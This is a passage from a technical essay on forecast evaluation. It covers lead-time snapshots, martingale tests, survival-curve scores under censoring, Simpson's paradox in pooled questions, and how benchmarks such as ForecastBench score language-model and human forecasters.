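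For a study of bias, snapshots at fixed lead times are simpler and more informative. The evaluator takes the forecasts that stood at set times before the deadline, for example 90, 30 and 7 days, and reports each lead time separately. For prediction markets open longer than 91 days, *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, uses dates 90, 60, 30, 7 and 1 days before the close. Metaculus also offers a "spot score" based on the forecast at one specified time.

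As with the PredictionBook data earlier, the evaluator has to measure time from the scheduled deadline, not from the resolution. With a hazard rate of 0.05, the correct forecast is 0.36 one month before an event that happens after four months, but 0.05 one month before the deadline if the event never happens. If time were measured from the resolution, all the higher forecasts would belong to events that happened, and the forecasts would look far too low.

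### Forecasts that keep falling

Snapshots of a good forecaster's predictions usually show the fall described in the first section. With a hazard rate of 0.05 a month, the correct forecast for an event that hasn't happened is 0.45 with twelve months left, 0.26 with six and 0.05 with one. An observer could predict nearly every one of these changes, but the table shows why the forecaster was still right to start at 0.45 rather than lower.

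| After six months | Probability | New forecast | Change from 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event has happened | 0.26 | 1 | +0.55 |
| The event has not happened | 0.74 | 0.26 | −0.19 |
| Average | | 0.45 | 0 |

The forecast falls in about three cases out of four, but the rises are larger and balance the falls exactly, so a lower starting forecast would have been too low on average.

Statisticians call this balance the martingale property. It requires today's forecast to equal the average of the forecasts the same forecaster might hold later. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) gives the correct formula but also paraphrases it too strongly, as a rule that the direction of an update should be unpredictable. The essay *Rational predictions often update predictably* explains that the property restricts only the average change, so the direction can be predictable even without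 a deadline effect. Somebody who gives a candidate a 60 percent chance of winning should expect the next piece of news to favour that candidate more often than not. The forecast might rise to 63 percent two times out of three and otherwise fall to 54 percent, which averages to no change.

He and colleagues tested the property by regressing the change in a forecaster's belief on the initial belief. The slope should be zero, but they found positive slopes in many language models, meaning that the models tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. They compared beliefs at the beginning and end of a single piece of reasoning, so an approaching deadline can't explain the result.

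Over weeks or months, the test works only if the evaluator keeps each question in the data after it resolves, with a final forecast of 1 or 0. Suppose half the events have a hazard rate of 0.05 per month and the rest 0.0125. A perfect forecaster starts at 0.45 and 0.14, and after six months its forecasts for the events still open are 0.26 and 0.07. If the evaluator uses only these open events, the slope is −0.40, which wrongly suggests that the forecaster overreacts to news.

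*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies this regression to AI agents, along with a second test that compares the movement of beliefs with the reduction in uncertainty. For a yes-or-no event, movement is the sum of the squared changes in the forecast p, and uncertainty is p(1 − p). For a perfect forecaster, movement and the reduction in uncertainty should be equal on average. For the events with a hazard rate of 0.05, both are 0.105 over the six months, treating the change as a single step. Among the events that are still open, movement is only 0.037 and the reduction is 0.056, which suggests that the forecaster underreacts. An evaluator who drops the resolved questions could therefore conclude from the regression that a perfect forecaster overreacts, and from the second test that it underreacts.

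The passage of time also complicates comparisons between model and human updates. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) gave small language models 1,613 pairs of a Metaculus question and a later news item. They compared the change in each model's forecast with the change in the Metaculus community's forecast over the same period, and found the models' changes far too small. But part of the community's change may have been a response to the shorter time remaining rather than to the news. The prompts stated the new date, so ignoring it would be a fault, but a different one from ignoring the news. A third condition, with the new date and no news, would separate the two.

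Evaluators can tell whether drift reflects bias only by comparing forecasts with outcomes. *Rational predictions often update predictably* recommends checking the calibration of both first and revised forecasts over many questions. If the first forecasts are well calibrated but later ones become increasingly underconfident, the forecaster is probably updating too slowly.

A steep fall in a forecast probability can be correct. In the two-speed example, a forecaster that knows the mix of fast and slow events starts with a probability of 0.72 that an event will happen within twelve months. If the event is still open after six months, it is probably slow, and the forecaster lowers the probability to 0.30. This matches the outcomes, since 30 percent of the events still open at that point happen before the deadline. The forecaster that assumes a single rate lowers its probability only from 0.83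 to 0.59.

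## How should a forecast of when something will happen be scored?

An evaluator who asks only whether an event will happen within twelve months must wait twelve months to score the answer fairly. If the forecaster also gives probabilities for one month, two months and so on, scoring can begin after the first month. Lehmann recommends collecting forecasts in this form for events without a fixed date.

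### A curve instead of a deadline

A forecast of when an event will happen can be given as a curve F(t), the probability that the event has happened by time t. The forecaster's survival curve is S(t) = 1 − F(t). The evaluator can score F(t) at any date that has passed. In the earlier example of 2,000 events with a hazard rate of 0.05 a month, half the questions had three-month deadlines and half had twelve-month ones. With curves, the evaluator could score the three-month probability for all 2,000 events after three months. The forecast for each would be 0.139, and about 279 events, the same fraction, would have happened. Early yeses don't distort the score because the events that haven't happened are scored too.

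Curves also make it easier to compare errors across horizons, because the errors at one month and at twelve months can come from the same events instead of different questions.

The evaluator can't learn anything about dates that haven't arrived. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026) point out that after two years of observation, any five-year probability is an extrapolation. Two forecasters whose probabilities agree for the first two years and then diverge have to get the same score.

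### Squared error at every date

At a single date t, the Brier score works as before:

Brier score at t = average of (F(t) − y(t))²,

where y(t) is 1 if the event has happened by t and 0 if it hasn't. The integrated Brier score averages this over all dates up to a chosen end τ:

integrated Brier score = (1/τ) ∫₀^τ (Brier score at t) dt.

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, adds up the squared error over time instead of averaging it:

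CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − y(t))² dt.

The CRPS is in units of time. If a forecaster is certain that an event will happen at month 6 and it happens at month 4, the CRPS is 2 months. A forecaster that assumes a constant hazard rate of 0.15 a month scores 1.3 months for the same event.

All three scores are proper if the evaluator can observe every outcome. They don't show the direction of the errors, so the evaluator should also plot the mean signed error against t.

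Impatient forecasters have an incentive to exaggerate the chance of early events, and Hoga and Lehmann show that this applies to the CRPS too. Curves also offer a way to avoid this incentive. The evaluator can give the forecaster its squared-error score for each date when that date arrives, whether or not the event has happened. The score then comes after the same delay for a yes and a no, so impatience changes how much the forecaster cares about each date but not its best answer.

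### Equal areas, different curves

A quick check for bias that compares the areas under the forecast and observed survival curves can miss large errors. The area under a survival curve equals the mean waiting time, so the check only tests whether the two means match.

In the two-speed example, the true mean is 11 months. A forecaster that gives every event a hazard rate of 1/11 (about 0.091) a month also forecasts a mean of 11 months.

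| Months since forecast | 3 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of events still to happen | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Forecast survival curve | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

The forecast curve is too high until about month 17 and too low afterwards. The early error adds 1.9 months to the area and the late error removes 1.9 months, so the areas match exactly. The forecaster expects too few events in the first year and too many by the end of the third.

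The CRPS does reveal the fault. This forecaster's average score is 7.71 months, worse than the 7.34 months for a forecaster that gives every event the true overall curve.

### When observation stops early

Censoring means that observation stops before the outcome is known. On a forecasting benchmark, this usually happens because all the questions are scored on the same day, when some have been open for a year and others for only three months.

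Suppose the evaluator wants the Brier score at twelve months for 1,000 events, but has watched half of them for only three months and the other half for twelve. Every event again has a hazard rate of 0.05.

| Status when scored | Events | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happened in the first three months | 139 | 1 | 139 |
| Happened between months 3 and 12, while watched | 156 | 2 | 312 |
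| Watched for twelve months, has not happened | 274 | 2 | 549 |
| Observation stopped at three months | 430 | 0 | 0 |

If the evaluator drops the last group, 52 percent of the remaining events happened, although the true probability is 45 percent. The standard correction is to weight each known outcome by one over the probability that the event was still under observation when its outcome became known. After month 3, the evaluator is watching only half of the events, so each outcome that becomes known after that counts twice. The weighted share is 451 out of 1,000, which rounds to the true 45 percent.

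If G(t) is the probability that an event is still under observation at time t, its contribution to the weighted Brier score at t is

- (1 − F(t))² / G(z) if it happened at time z, no later than t
- F(t)² / G(t) if it was under observation at t and hadn't happened
- 0 if observation stopped before t without the event.

Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021) show in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* that this score is proper if the weights are right and the length of observation is unrelated to the features of each case. Otherwise it can favour a false forecast. In one of their examples, a false distribution scored better (0.204) than the true one (0.220).

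A benchmark can easily break the second condition by adding a new topic. Suppose half the questions are on a new topic and half on an old one, and every event has a 0.45 chance of happening within twelve months. The evaluator has watched 20 percent of the new questions and 80 percent of the old ones for twelve months, and the rest of both for three. If it uses the same weights for both topics, a forecaster gets the best score by saying 0.55 for the new topic and 0.42 for the old one, instead of 0.45 for both.

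Common software makes this mistake likely. *Tabular Foundation Models Can Do Survival Analysis* (2026) notes that a standard library estimates one G(t) for all cases by default, which assumes that observation time doesn't depend on a case's features. The evaluator could estimate G(t) separately for each topic or, if they know when each question opened, select by deadline, as before, and score F(t) only for questions that opened at least t ago. The second method needs no weights and gives the right answer for both topics, but comparing dates still requires using the same questions at each one.

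*When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues, 2022) argues that, even with perfect weights, the weighted Brier score favours survival curves that are too low if some events have not happened when a study ends. This conflicts with Rindt and colleagues' derivation, and it seems to come from a formula that omits the cases still waiting and under observation at the end. The share of cases in that state at time t is S(t) × G(t), where S is the true survival curve and G(t) is the probability of still being under observation at t. Dividing by G(t) gives S(t), so no bias remains. The paper's advice to stop the integral early, for example at the 80th percentile of observed times, is still sensible, because a few cases with large weights can determine the score late in a study.

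The CRPS also needs adjusting. In *Countdown Regression*, Avati, Duan and colleagues (2018) proposed a version for censored data and said it was proper. For events that happened, it adds up errors over all later dates, but for censored events it stops when observation stops. If observation of every event stops at date c, the score penalises low probabilities after c but never high ones. Rindt and colleagues point out that a forecaster then does best by declaring the event certain to happen by c. In their example, a false distribution scored 1.6 and the true one 3.9 (lower is better). To fix this when the evaluator knows c, Jonkers and colleagues stop adding up errors at c for every event, including those that happened.

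The censored log-likelihood needs no weights. Each case contributes

- ln f(z) if the event happened at time z
- ln S(z) if observation stopped at z without the event,

where f is the slope of F. Higher is better. Rindt and colleagues prove that this score is proper as long as observation time and event time are unrelated among cases with the same known features. An evaluator can therefore watch one topic for longer than another. The condition fails if a platform withdraws questions once the event starts to look unlikely, and the weighted scores fail then too.

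A forecaster who gives probabilities for only a few dates hasn't specified the slope, f(z). The evaluator can replace f(z) with the probability that the forecaster gave to the interval in which the event happened, but every forecaster must then use the same intervals. Zobolas and colleagues instead estimated slopes by interpolating between dates. When they kept only 2 percent of the dates, one model's penalty fell from 3.07 to 2.50, although the model hadn't improved. When all models used the same dates, the log-likelihood separated good models from bad ones more clearly than the integrated Brier score did.

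An evaluator should never use the forecast itself to fill in missing outcomes. *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (Yanagisawa, 2023) extends several scores to censored data with weights that depend on the true distribution of event times, which nobody knows in practice. When Jonkers and colleagues took the weights from each forecast instead, three of the five scores of this kind ranked the true distribution last out of five in one of their four simulated settings.

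### Ranking and timing

The concordance index measures discrimination in forecasts of timing. It uses pairs in which the evaluator saw one event happen while the other was still waiting, and checks whether the forecaster gave the earlier event the higher risk:

concordance = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / all such pairs.

*Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions* (Haider, Hoehn and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with five patients, who form ten pairs. The risk scores put seven of the pairs in the right order, so concordance is 0.7.

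Concordance scores only how well a model ranks cases, not the times it predicts. Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that a model can predict twice the true time for every case and still rank the cases perfectly. They reviewed 92 papers on survival models and judged that about 72 percent used measures that didn't fit their stated aim, often without stating or justifying their assumptions about censoring. Concordance also isn't a proper score, as Rindt and colleagues showed by constructing a case in which the true distribution had a concordance of 0.54 and a false one 0.75.

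D-calibration, short for distribution calibration, tests whether the times at which events happen match the forecast probability distributions. For each event, the evaluator finds S(z), the probability the forecaster gave that the event would happen later than z, the time it actually happened. If the forecasts are calibrated, a tenth of these values should fall between 0.9 and 1, another tenth between 0.8 and 0.9, and so on. A chi-squared test checks whether the ten groups differ in size by more than chance would explain.

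Censored cases have no S(z), so the test spreads each one evenly over the values that remain possible, as *Toward Conditional Distribution Calibration in Survival Prediction* (2024) describes. If the curve has fallen to 0.25 when observation stops, the case counts as 0.4 in each of the two lowest groups and 0.2 in the third. This evens out the groups, so heavy censoring makes the test easier to pass.

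The next table applies these measures to five forecasters of the two-speed events, with no censoring. The last two columns show the shares of events that fell in the earliest and latest tenths of their forecast curves. Both shares should be 0.10.

| Forecaster | Mean waiting time (months) | CRPS (months) | Log penalty | Concordance | Earliest tenth | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rate for each event | 11 | 5.50 | 2.84 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
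| True overall curve for every event | 11 | 7.34 | 3.19 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Rate of 0.091 for every event | 11 | 7.71 | 3.40 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Rate of 0.15 for every event | 6.7 | 7.79 | 3.55 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Every rate doubled | 5.5 | 6.42 | 3.15 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.32 |

The forecaster in the second row passes D-calibration perfectly, although it can't distinguish fast events from slow ones. Haider and colleagues make the same point about a population's average survival curve, which passes the test but contains no information about individual patients. The forecaster that doubles every rate has the best possible concordance, but nearly a third of the events fall in the latest tenth of its curves. For both single-rate forecasters, too many events fall at both ends of the curves, because real waiting times vary more than a single rate allows.

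The same proportional error in the forecast rate also raises the CRPS more for slow events than for fast ones, but raises the log penalty equally for both. Forecasting twice the true rate adds 0.17 months to the average CRPS of a fast event and 1.67 months to that of a slow one, because the error on the slow event lasts ten times as long. It adds 0.31 to the log penalty in both cases. An average CRPS over a set of fast and slow events therefore mostly measures performance on the slow ones.

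### Language models and cancer survival

In *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators*, Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues (2026) asked language models for whole survival curves. They turned patients' records into short written descriptions and had each model give 21 survival probabilities, at half-year intervals from 0 to 10 years. The main results are for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, which received no training on the task.

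The patients had lung, breast, colorectal, pancreatic or prostate cancer. One cohort came from MSK-CHORD, a public data set, and the other from private records of the Providence hospital network. For comparison, the researchers trained a random survival forest on each cancer in each cohort. This type of model averages the survival curves from many decision trees.

The language model's best result was for prostate cancer in MSK-CHORD, where its estimates of survival time were off by 5.52 years on average, against 6.58 for the forest. But it was worse than the forest at identifying which patients would die first, with a concordance of 0.75 against 0.82, and its integrated Brier score was also worse. Its concordance was below the forest's for all five cancers in both cohorts.

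The advantage in years is less reliable than it looks. Only 35 percent of those prostate patients had died, so the researchers estimated a date of death for the other 65 percent from the training data. The recorded times averaged 3.1 years, so an average error of more than five years must depend heavily on these estimated dates. The language model's curves also stopped at ten years, while the forest's covered the full follow-up. For most other cancers the forest had the smaller error, for example 2.16 years against 2.35 for lung cancer in MSK-CHORD.

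The paper's results section reports that the language model failed D-calibration for every cancer in both cohorts, but its discussion contradicts this by saying the model was well calibrated for colorectal and prostate cancer in Providence. The supplementary table supports the results section, since all ten of the language model's p-values are 0.01 or lower. The forest passed for all five cancers in MSK-CHORD, with p-values from 0.08 to 0.40, and for pancreatic cancer in Providence, with a p-value of 0.78. Some of the failures may be due to the large samples, because a test on 9,280 breast cancer patients can detect very small errors.

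The researchers compared the language model's average survival curve with the Kaplan–Meier curve, an estimate of actual survival that allows for censoring. *Conformalized Survival Distributions* (2024) describes this comparison as a calibration check in its own right. The two curves were closest for the first three years in MSK-CHORD and the first five in Providence. After that, the model's survival probabilities were increasingly too low for nearly all the cancers. An evaluator who had asked only about two-year survival would have missed most of this error.

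One possible cause is the selection seen in the two-speed example. The sickest patients die first, and a forecaster that doesn't lower its hazard rate enough for the rest will predict too few long-term survivors. Outdated knowledge of cancer treatment would have a similar effect, and the published results don't distinguish between the two.

The forests made a different error, with curves that tended to start too high and, for some cancers in Providence, later drifted too low. Zambrano Chaves and colleagues call a survival model over-optimistic if the area under its curve is too large and over-pessimistic if it is too small. A curve that starts too high and ends too low could show almost no bias by this measure.

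### What a curve costs

Asking for a curve takes more work than asking for one probability, and the answers may be incoherent. A forecaster who answers separate questions about six and twelve months might give the shorter period the higher probability, even though anything that happens within six months also happens within twelve.

The evaluator can prevent a forecast survival curve from rising by asking for the chance that the event happens in each period, given that it hasn't happened before. If the answers for three successive periods are 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1, the probability that the event still hasn't happened after the third is 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.9, or about 0.61. Each answer between 0 and 1 can only lower this probability or leave it unchanged. But the forecaster may find these conditional questions harder, and an error in an early period affects every later point on the curve.

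The cancer study suggests that current language models can handle the format. GPT-5.6-Sol returned a correctly formatted answer to every query, which was one reason the researchers chose it from nine models. When they repeated the MSK-CHORD forecasts three times, a patient's predicted survival time typically varied by only 0.23 years. But cancer survival is an unusually easy subject for this format, because doctors have published survival curves for decades. Comparable curves may not exist for a ceasefire or a new technology, so a language model might fill in the 21 points by assuming a constant hazard rate.

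For such events, probabilities for a few dates may be enough. Five of them, at 1, 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, would be enough to show the change of sign in the two-speed example, and the evaluator could average the five Brier scores without guessing the curve between dates. The curve doesn't have to reach 1, because some events never happen. If it doesn't, the mean waiting time is infinite, but the evaluator can still compute the Brier score at each date.

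Forecasts of whether the same event will happen by different dates are not independent, because an event that has happened by month 3 has also happened by months 6, 12 and 24. Five forecasts about one event are therefore much less informative than forecasts about five unrelated events. When calculating confidence intervals, the evaluator should resample whole events, keeping all the dates for each event together.

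## What happens when unlike questions are averaged together?

Even when every question has the same deadline, the mix of questions can determine whether a forecaster looks optimistic or pessimistic. The forecaster in the two-speed example gives every event a 0.36 probability of happening within three months. Whether that is too high or too low on average depends on how many of the events are fast.

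| Share of events that are fast | Forecast | Share that happen | Mean signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.36 | 0.65 | −0.29 |
| 50% | 0.36 | 0.46 | −0.10 |
| 35% | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 0.27 | +0.10 |

In every row, the forecasts are 0.41 too low for fast events and 0.22 too high for slow ones. The rows differ only in how much weight each group gets. An evaluator who writes questions from this week's headlines will probably get mostly fast events, and one who works from a list of long-term risks will get mostly slow ones. If the events are welcome, the first evaluator will call the forecaster pessimistic and the second will call it optimistic.

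Changing the mix of questions can flip the sign of the average error only if the errors in the two groups have opposite signs. The forecaster that doubles every hazard rate gives probabilities that are too high for both kinds of event, so no mix can make them look too low on average.

### Simpson's paradox

Comparisons between forecasters are less reliable, because the overall ranking can reverse even when the same forecaster does better in every category. Suppose one forecaster uses the correct hazard rates and another uses 0.3 for fast events and 0.08 for slow ones. Both forecast three months ahead, but on different questions.

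| Forecaster | Brier score, fast events | Brier score, slow events | Share of its questions that are fast | Overall Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rates | 0.173 | 0.120 | 80% | 0.163 |
| Rates of 0.3 and 0.08 | 0.207 | 0.125 | 20% | 0.142 |

The forecaster with the correct rates scores better on both kinds of event but worse overall, because most of its questions are about fast events. Fast events have a true probability of 0.78 at three months, which is closer to even odds than the 0.14 of slow events, so they are harder to predict.

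This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021) traces the name to a 1972 paper by Blyth, who chose it because of Edward Simpson's 1951 work on the problem. It also distinguishes the surprise of seeing a reversal from the harder problem of deciding which figures to act on. That decision is easy here because the overall scores differ due to which questions each forecaster received, so the evaluator should rely on the scores for each kind of event.

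Pooling can also create apparent skill, as Hamill and Juras showed for weather forecasts in 2006. Suppose it rains on 80 percent of days in one town and 20 percent in another. A forecaster who knows only these rates forecasts 0.8 every day in the first town and 0.2 in the second, and gets a Brier score of 0.16. That is better than the 0.25 from a constant forecast of 0.5 for both towns, but it shows no skill beyond knowing each town's average. Deadlines had the same effect on Murphy's resolution term, as described earlier, and topics can have it too. A forecaster can beat a single overall base rate just by knowing that long-shot candidates win less often than share prices rise.

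### Rare events in simulated worlds

The choice of questions can matter a lot in tests of language models. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to forecast events in simulated worlds. One part of the test used eight games of FreeCiv, a strategy game about rival civilizations. The researchers stopped each game at turn 60 and played it out from there 1,000 times to estimate the true probability of each event.

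On 750 questions with true probabilities between 5 and 95 percent, every model's forecasts were too low on average. On 300 questions about rare events, with true probabilities of 5 percent or less, the average true probability was 2 percent, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 13 to 34 percent. An evaluator could therefore make any of these models' forecasts too high or too low on average by changing the share of rare-event questions.

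Lee and colleagues sorted the questions by their true probabilities, which the forecasts barely followed (the correlation was 0.19). A forecaster that says about 0.25 to everything would show the same pattern, so the pattern doesn't mean that the models treat rare events differently from ordinary ones. As in the earlier table of 300 events, averages taken at a fixed true probability are pulled towards the middle.

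The mix also changed how the models compared with a constant forecast of 50 percent. All 24 models did worse than this constant on the 750 mid-range questions. When Lee and colleagues added the 300 rare events and 50 questions from the top end of the probability scale, nine models beat it.

Grouping forecasts by horizon doesn't remove the problem if the mix of questions changes with the horizon. In Micropolis, a city simulator, the models' normalized error on numerical questions rose from 0.028 at three game years ahead to 0.050 at ten. Their error on yes-or-no questions did not rise, and Lee and colleagues attribute this to the changing mix of questions.

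### Human forecasts of AI progress

The clearest real cases of cancelling errors come from human forecasts about AI. In 2019 the research funder Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament on AI progress from Metaculus. By June 2023, 69 of the tournament's 111 questions had resolved unambiguously.

Each question asked for a number, and Metaculus combined the answers into a probability distribution. Open Philanthropy's analysis reversed the scale for measures on which lower numbers meant faster progress, then checked whether the true values were spread evenly across the percentiles of these distributions, much as D-calibration does. A statistical test on all the questions together found no departure from an even spread.

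The errors differed by category. Forecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, but that error could have been due to chance. In a regression, benchmarks differed significantly from each of the other categories (p < 0.01).

"No bias" was therefore a poor summary, but "too optimistic about computing" would also need qualifying. Some of the computing questions were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which, according to the analysis, mostly run numerical simulations and have little to do with AI. Counts of new papers over six months may depend more on conference dates than on the growth of the field. The pooled test was also weak evidence, because opposite errors would put too many true values at both ends of the distributions, and a test on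 69 questions could easily miss that.

A later survey has a similar pattern. Epoch AI analysed the answers of 421 people whom the AI Digest, a website that explains AI, had asked to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The last column of the table is the change that happened divided by the change that the median respondent forecast, so 1 means that progress was as fast as expected. This ratio is not part of Epoch AI's analysis.

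| Indicator | At time of forecast | Median forecast | Result | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.78 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.02 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 2.27 |
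| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.15 |

The respondents' benchmark forecasts were about right overall, though much too low on Cybench. They expected about half the revenue that the companies reached and three times the actual public concern. Part of the revenue error may come from the survey, which gave an OpenAI figure from August 2024 as the starting point. Epoch AI estimates that a current figure would have raised forecasts to at most about $19 billion, still far too low.

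Any single number summarizing the seven paces depends on the evaluator's choices. Their average is 1.20, which suggests that people expected slower progress than occurred, but their median is 1.06. The average drops to 1.02 if revenue is excluded and rises to 1.37 if public concern is excluded. Measuring revenue growth on a logarithmic scale lowers its pace to 1.52 and the overall average to 1.09.

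The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, grades its scenario *AI 2027* in a similar way. It compares real progress on several indicators with progress in the scenario and combines the comparisons into a single pace figure. That figure depends on which indicators the group includes and how it weights them, so a change between updates is informative only if both stay the same.

### Choosing the weights

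One remedy is to fix the weights in advance instead of letting them depend on which questions happen to be available. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, extended Murphy's and Yates's decompositions to scores with any weights. They needed this for the US intelligence tournament described earlier, because forecasters could update every day and a plain average over all the days would have given the most weight to the questions that were open longest. In their version, a forecast on a question that was open for n days gets a weight of 1/(J × n), where J is the number of questions, so every question counts equally.

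This doesn't make every topic count equally. To do that, an evaluator can use the same formulas but give each question a weight of 1/(K × m), where K is the number of topics and m is the number of questions on that question's topic. If fast and slow events are the two topics, the three-month error in the two-speed example is then −0.10, however many questions each topic has.

Equal weights make results comparable, but they are still a choice, and −0.10 describes neither kind of event. Equal weights also increase the effect of chance. If 90 questions are on one topic and 10 on another, each question on the smaller topic counts nine times as much as one on the larger, and the weighted average is only about as precise as a plain average of 36 questions.

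Merkle and Hartman's other extension makes bias harder to study. Their questions had answers such as "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", so there was no consistent "yes" whose frequency they could calculate. They shuffled each question's answers at random, calculated the decomposition, and averaged the results over many shuffles. Swapping the two answers to a yes-or-no question turns an error of +0.2 into −0.2, so over many shuffles the errors cancel and a level bias disappears. All four forecasting systems in their example had a squared bias of 0.004 to 0.006, but these values are almost no help in judging whether the systems' probabilities for change, war or any other outcome were too high. The status-quo coding that Satopää and colleagues used, which Merkle and Hartman mention as an alternative, would keep the direction of the errors, but it doesn't work for questions about quantities with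 no obvious status quo.

### Forecasters who answered different questions

Weights can't help if one forecaster answered questions that another never saw. The simplest solution is to compare the two only on the questions they share, as Li and colleagues did for pairs of language models.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* estimates that differences in question difficulty account for 62 percent of the variation in performance. The paper tested an AI agent called BLF on two rounds of ForecastBench questions and compared it with two rivals, each of which had entered only one round. The scores are on the Brier Index, where higher is better.

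| | October round | November round | Gap to BLF's score on both rounds | Gap to BLF on shared questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLF | 71.9 | 74.9 | | |
| Grok 4.20 | 70.5 | | −2.8 | −1.4 |
| Foresight-32B | | 69.3 | −4.0 | −5.6 |

BLF's own scores suggest that the November questions were easier. Comparing only shared questions halves Grok's deficit and widens Foresight's.

Some forecasters have no questions in common. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported in October 2025 that the language model GPT-4.5 shared none with the superforecasters, who had answered in July 2024. ForecastBench therefore adjusts each score for the difficulty of the question:

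1. Estimate the difficulty of each question. For a question from a prediction market, this is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. For a question generated from a database, a regression treats every score as the sum of a forecaster effect and a question effect.
2. Subtract the difficulty from the forecaster's Brier score on that question.
3. Average the results, separately for market and dataset questions.
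4. Add back the average difficulty of all the questions of that type, which returns the result to the usual Brier scale.
5. Average the market and dataset scores, and convert the result to the Brier Index.

Suppose a forecaster says 0.7 and the market says 0.8 for an event that happens. The forecaster's penalty is 0.09 and the difficulty is 0.04, so the adjusted score is +0.05. On another question, the forecaster says 0.5 and the market says 0.6, and the event does not happen. The penalty rises to 0.25 and the difficulty to 0.36, so the adjusted score is −0.11. The two adjusted scores average −0.03, which means the forecaster did better than the market.

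For dataset questions, the regression compares forecasters indirectly, through others who share questions with them. If A beats B by 0.02 on the questions they share, and B beats C by 0.01 on theirs, the regression estimates that A would beat C by 0.03.

This inference assumes that a forecaster's advantage is the same on every kind of question, and it often isn't. Suppose the market knows the true rates and the forecaster again uses rates of 0.3 and 0.08. The adjustment correctly puts the forecaster behind the market, but by 0.028 if 80 percent of the forecaster's questions are fast and by 0.011 if 20 percent are.

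Dominus found a similar effect in the ForecastBench data. When the market's penalty on a question was 1 unit higher, the average forecaster's was only 0.67 higher, so forecasters looked better relative to the market on hard questions. But the effect on the comparison with humans was small, as correcting for the superforecasters' different mix of questions changed their adjusted market score by only 0.0006.

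Like the ordinary Brier score, the adjusted score doesn't show whether a forecaster's probabilities are too high or too low.

### Two boards and one total

ForecastBench helps guard against a misleading total by scoring market and dataset questions separately. In April 2026, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, superforecasters led the nearest AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. Their lead on dataset questions was much smaller, and the Forecasting Research Institute says AI systems caught up there in May.

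The total gives the two types of question, market and dataset, equal weight even though far fewer market questions have resolved. The superforecasters' total is based on 57 market questions and 521 dataset questions, so each market question counts about nine times as much as each dataset question.

The division into two types is also rough. Good Judgment objects that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record, are about the kind of data that the other type is meant to cover.

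### The Brier Index

In March 2026 the institute made the Brier Index its main measure. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score).

A perfect forecaster gets 100, and one that always says 0.5 gets 50. Taking the square root puts the score back on the scale of probabilities, so a forecaster that gives 0.7 to every event that happens and 0.3 to every event that doesn't gets 70. An index of 70 does not mean that 70 percent of the forecasts were right.

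Kučinskas and colleagues first described the index as strictly proper, but a reader pointed out that it isn't, and the Forecasting Research Institute agreed. On a single question, the index is 100 minus the absolute error in percentage points. A forecaster that believes an event has a 0.7 probability expects an index of 58 if it forecasts 0.7 and 70 if it forecasts 1. The incentive to exaggerate fades as the number of questions grows, because the square root is taken after averaging. The institute published an addendum explaining why the mistake doesn't affect the ForecastBench ranking.

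When there are several categories, the ranking of two systems can depend on whether the evaluator averages before or after taking the root. Suppose system A has Brier scores of 0.04 and 0.16 in two categories, and system B has 0.09 and 0.10. B has the better average Brier score, 0.095 against 0.10. But if the evaluator converts each category's score to the index and then averages, A ranks higher, with 70.0 against 69.2.

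### An index that moves by itself

The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts. Dominus traced the fall to step 4 of the adjustment. The superforecasters' adjusted score stayed at −0.0173, but the average difficulty that the benchmark adds back rose by 37 percent, to 0.077, as the pool of questions changed. Their index in August was therefore

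100 × (1 − √(−0.0173 + 0.0769)) = 75.6.

The order of forecasters on any one day is unaffected, because everyone's score has the same constant added, but comparisons between dates can be badly misleading. The superforecasters' 80.3 from April looks clearly better than the 76.6 of Cassi's system in August, but on the August scale Cassi is one point ahead. Gaps also shrink. The superforecasters' lead over the market price fell from 4.0 points to 3.3, though neither set of forecasts changed. Dominus recommends publishing the adjusted score itself, which doesn't drift this way.

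### Copying the market

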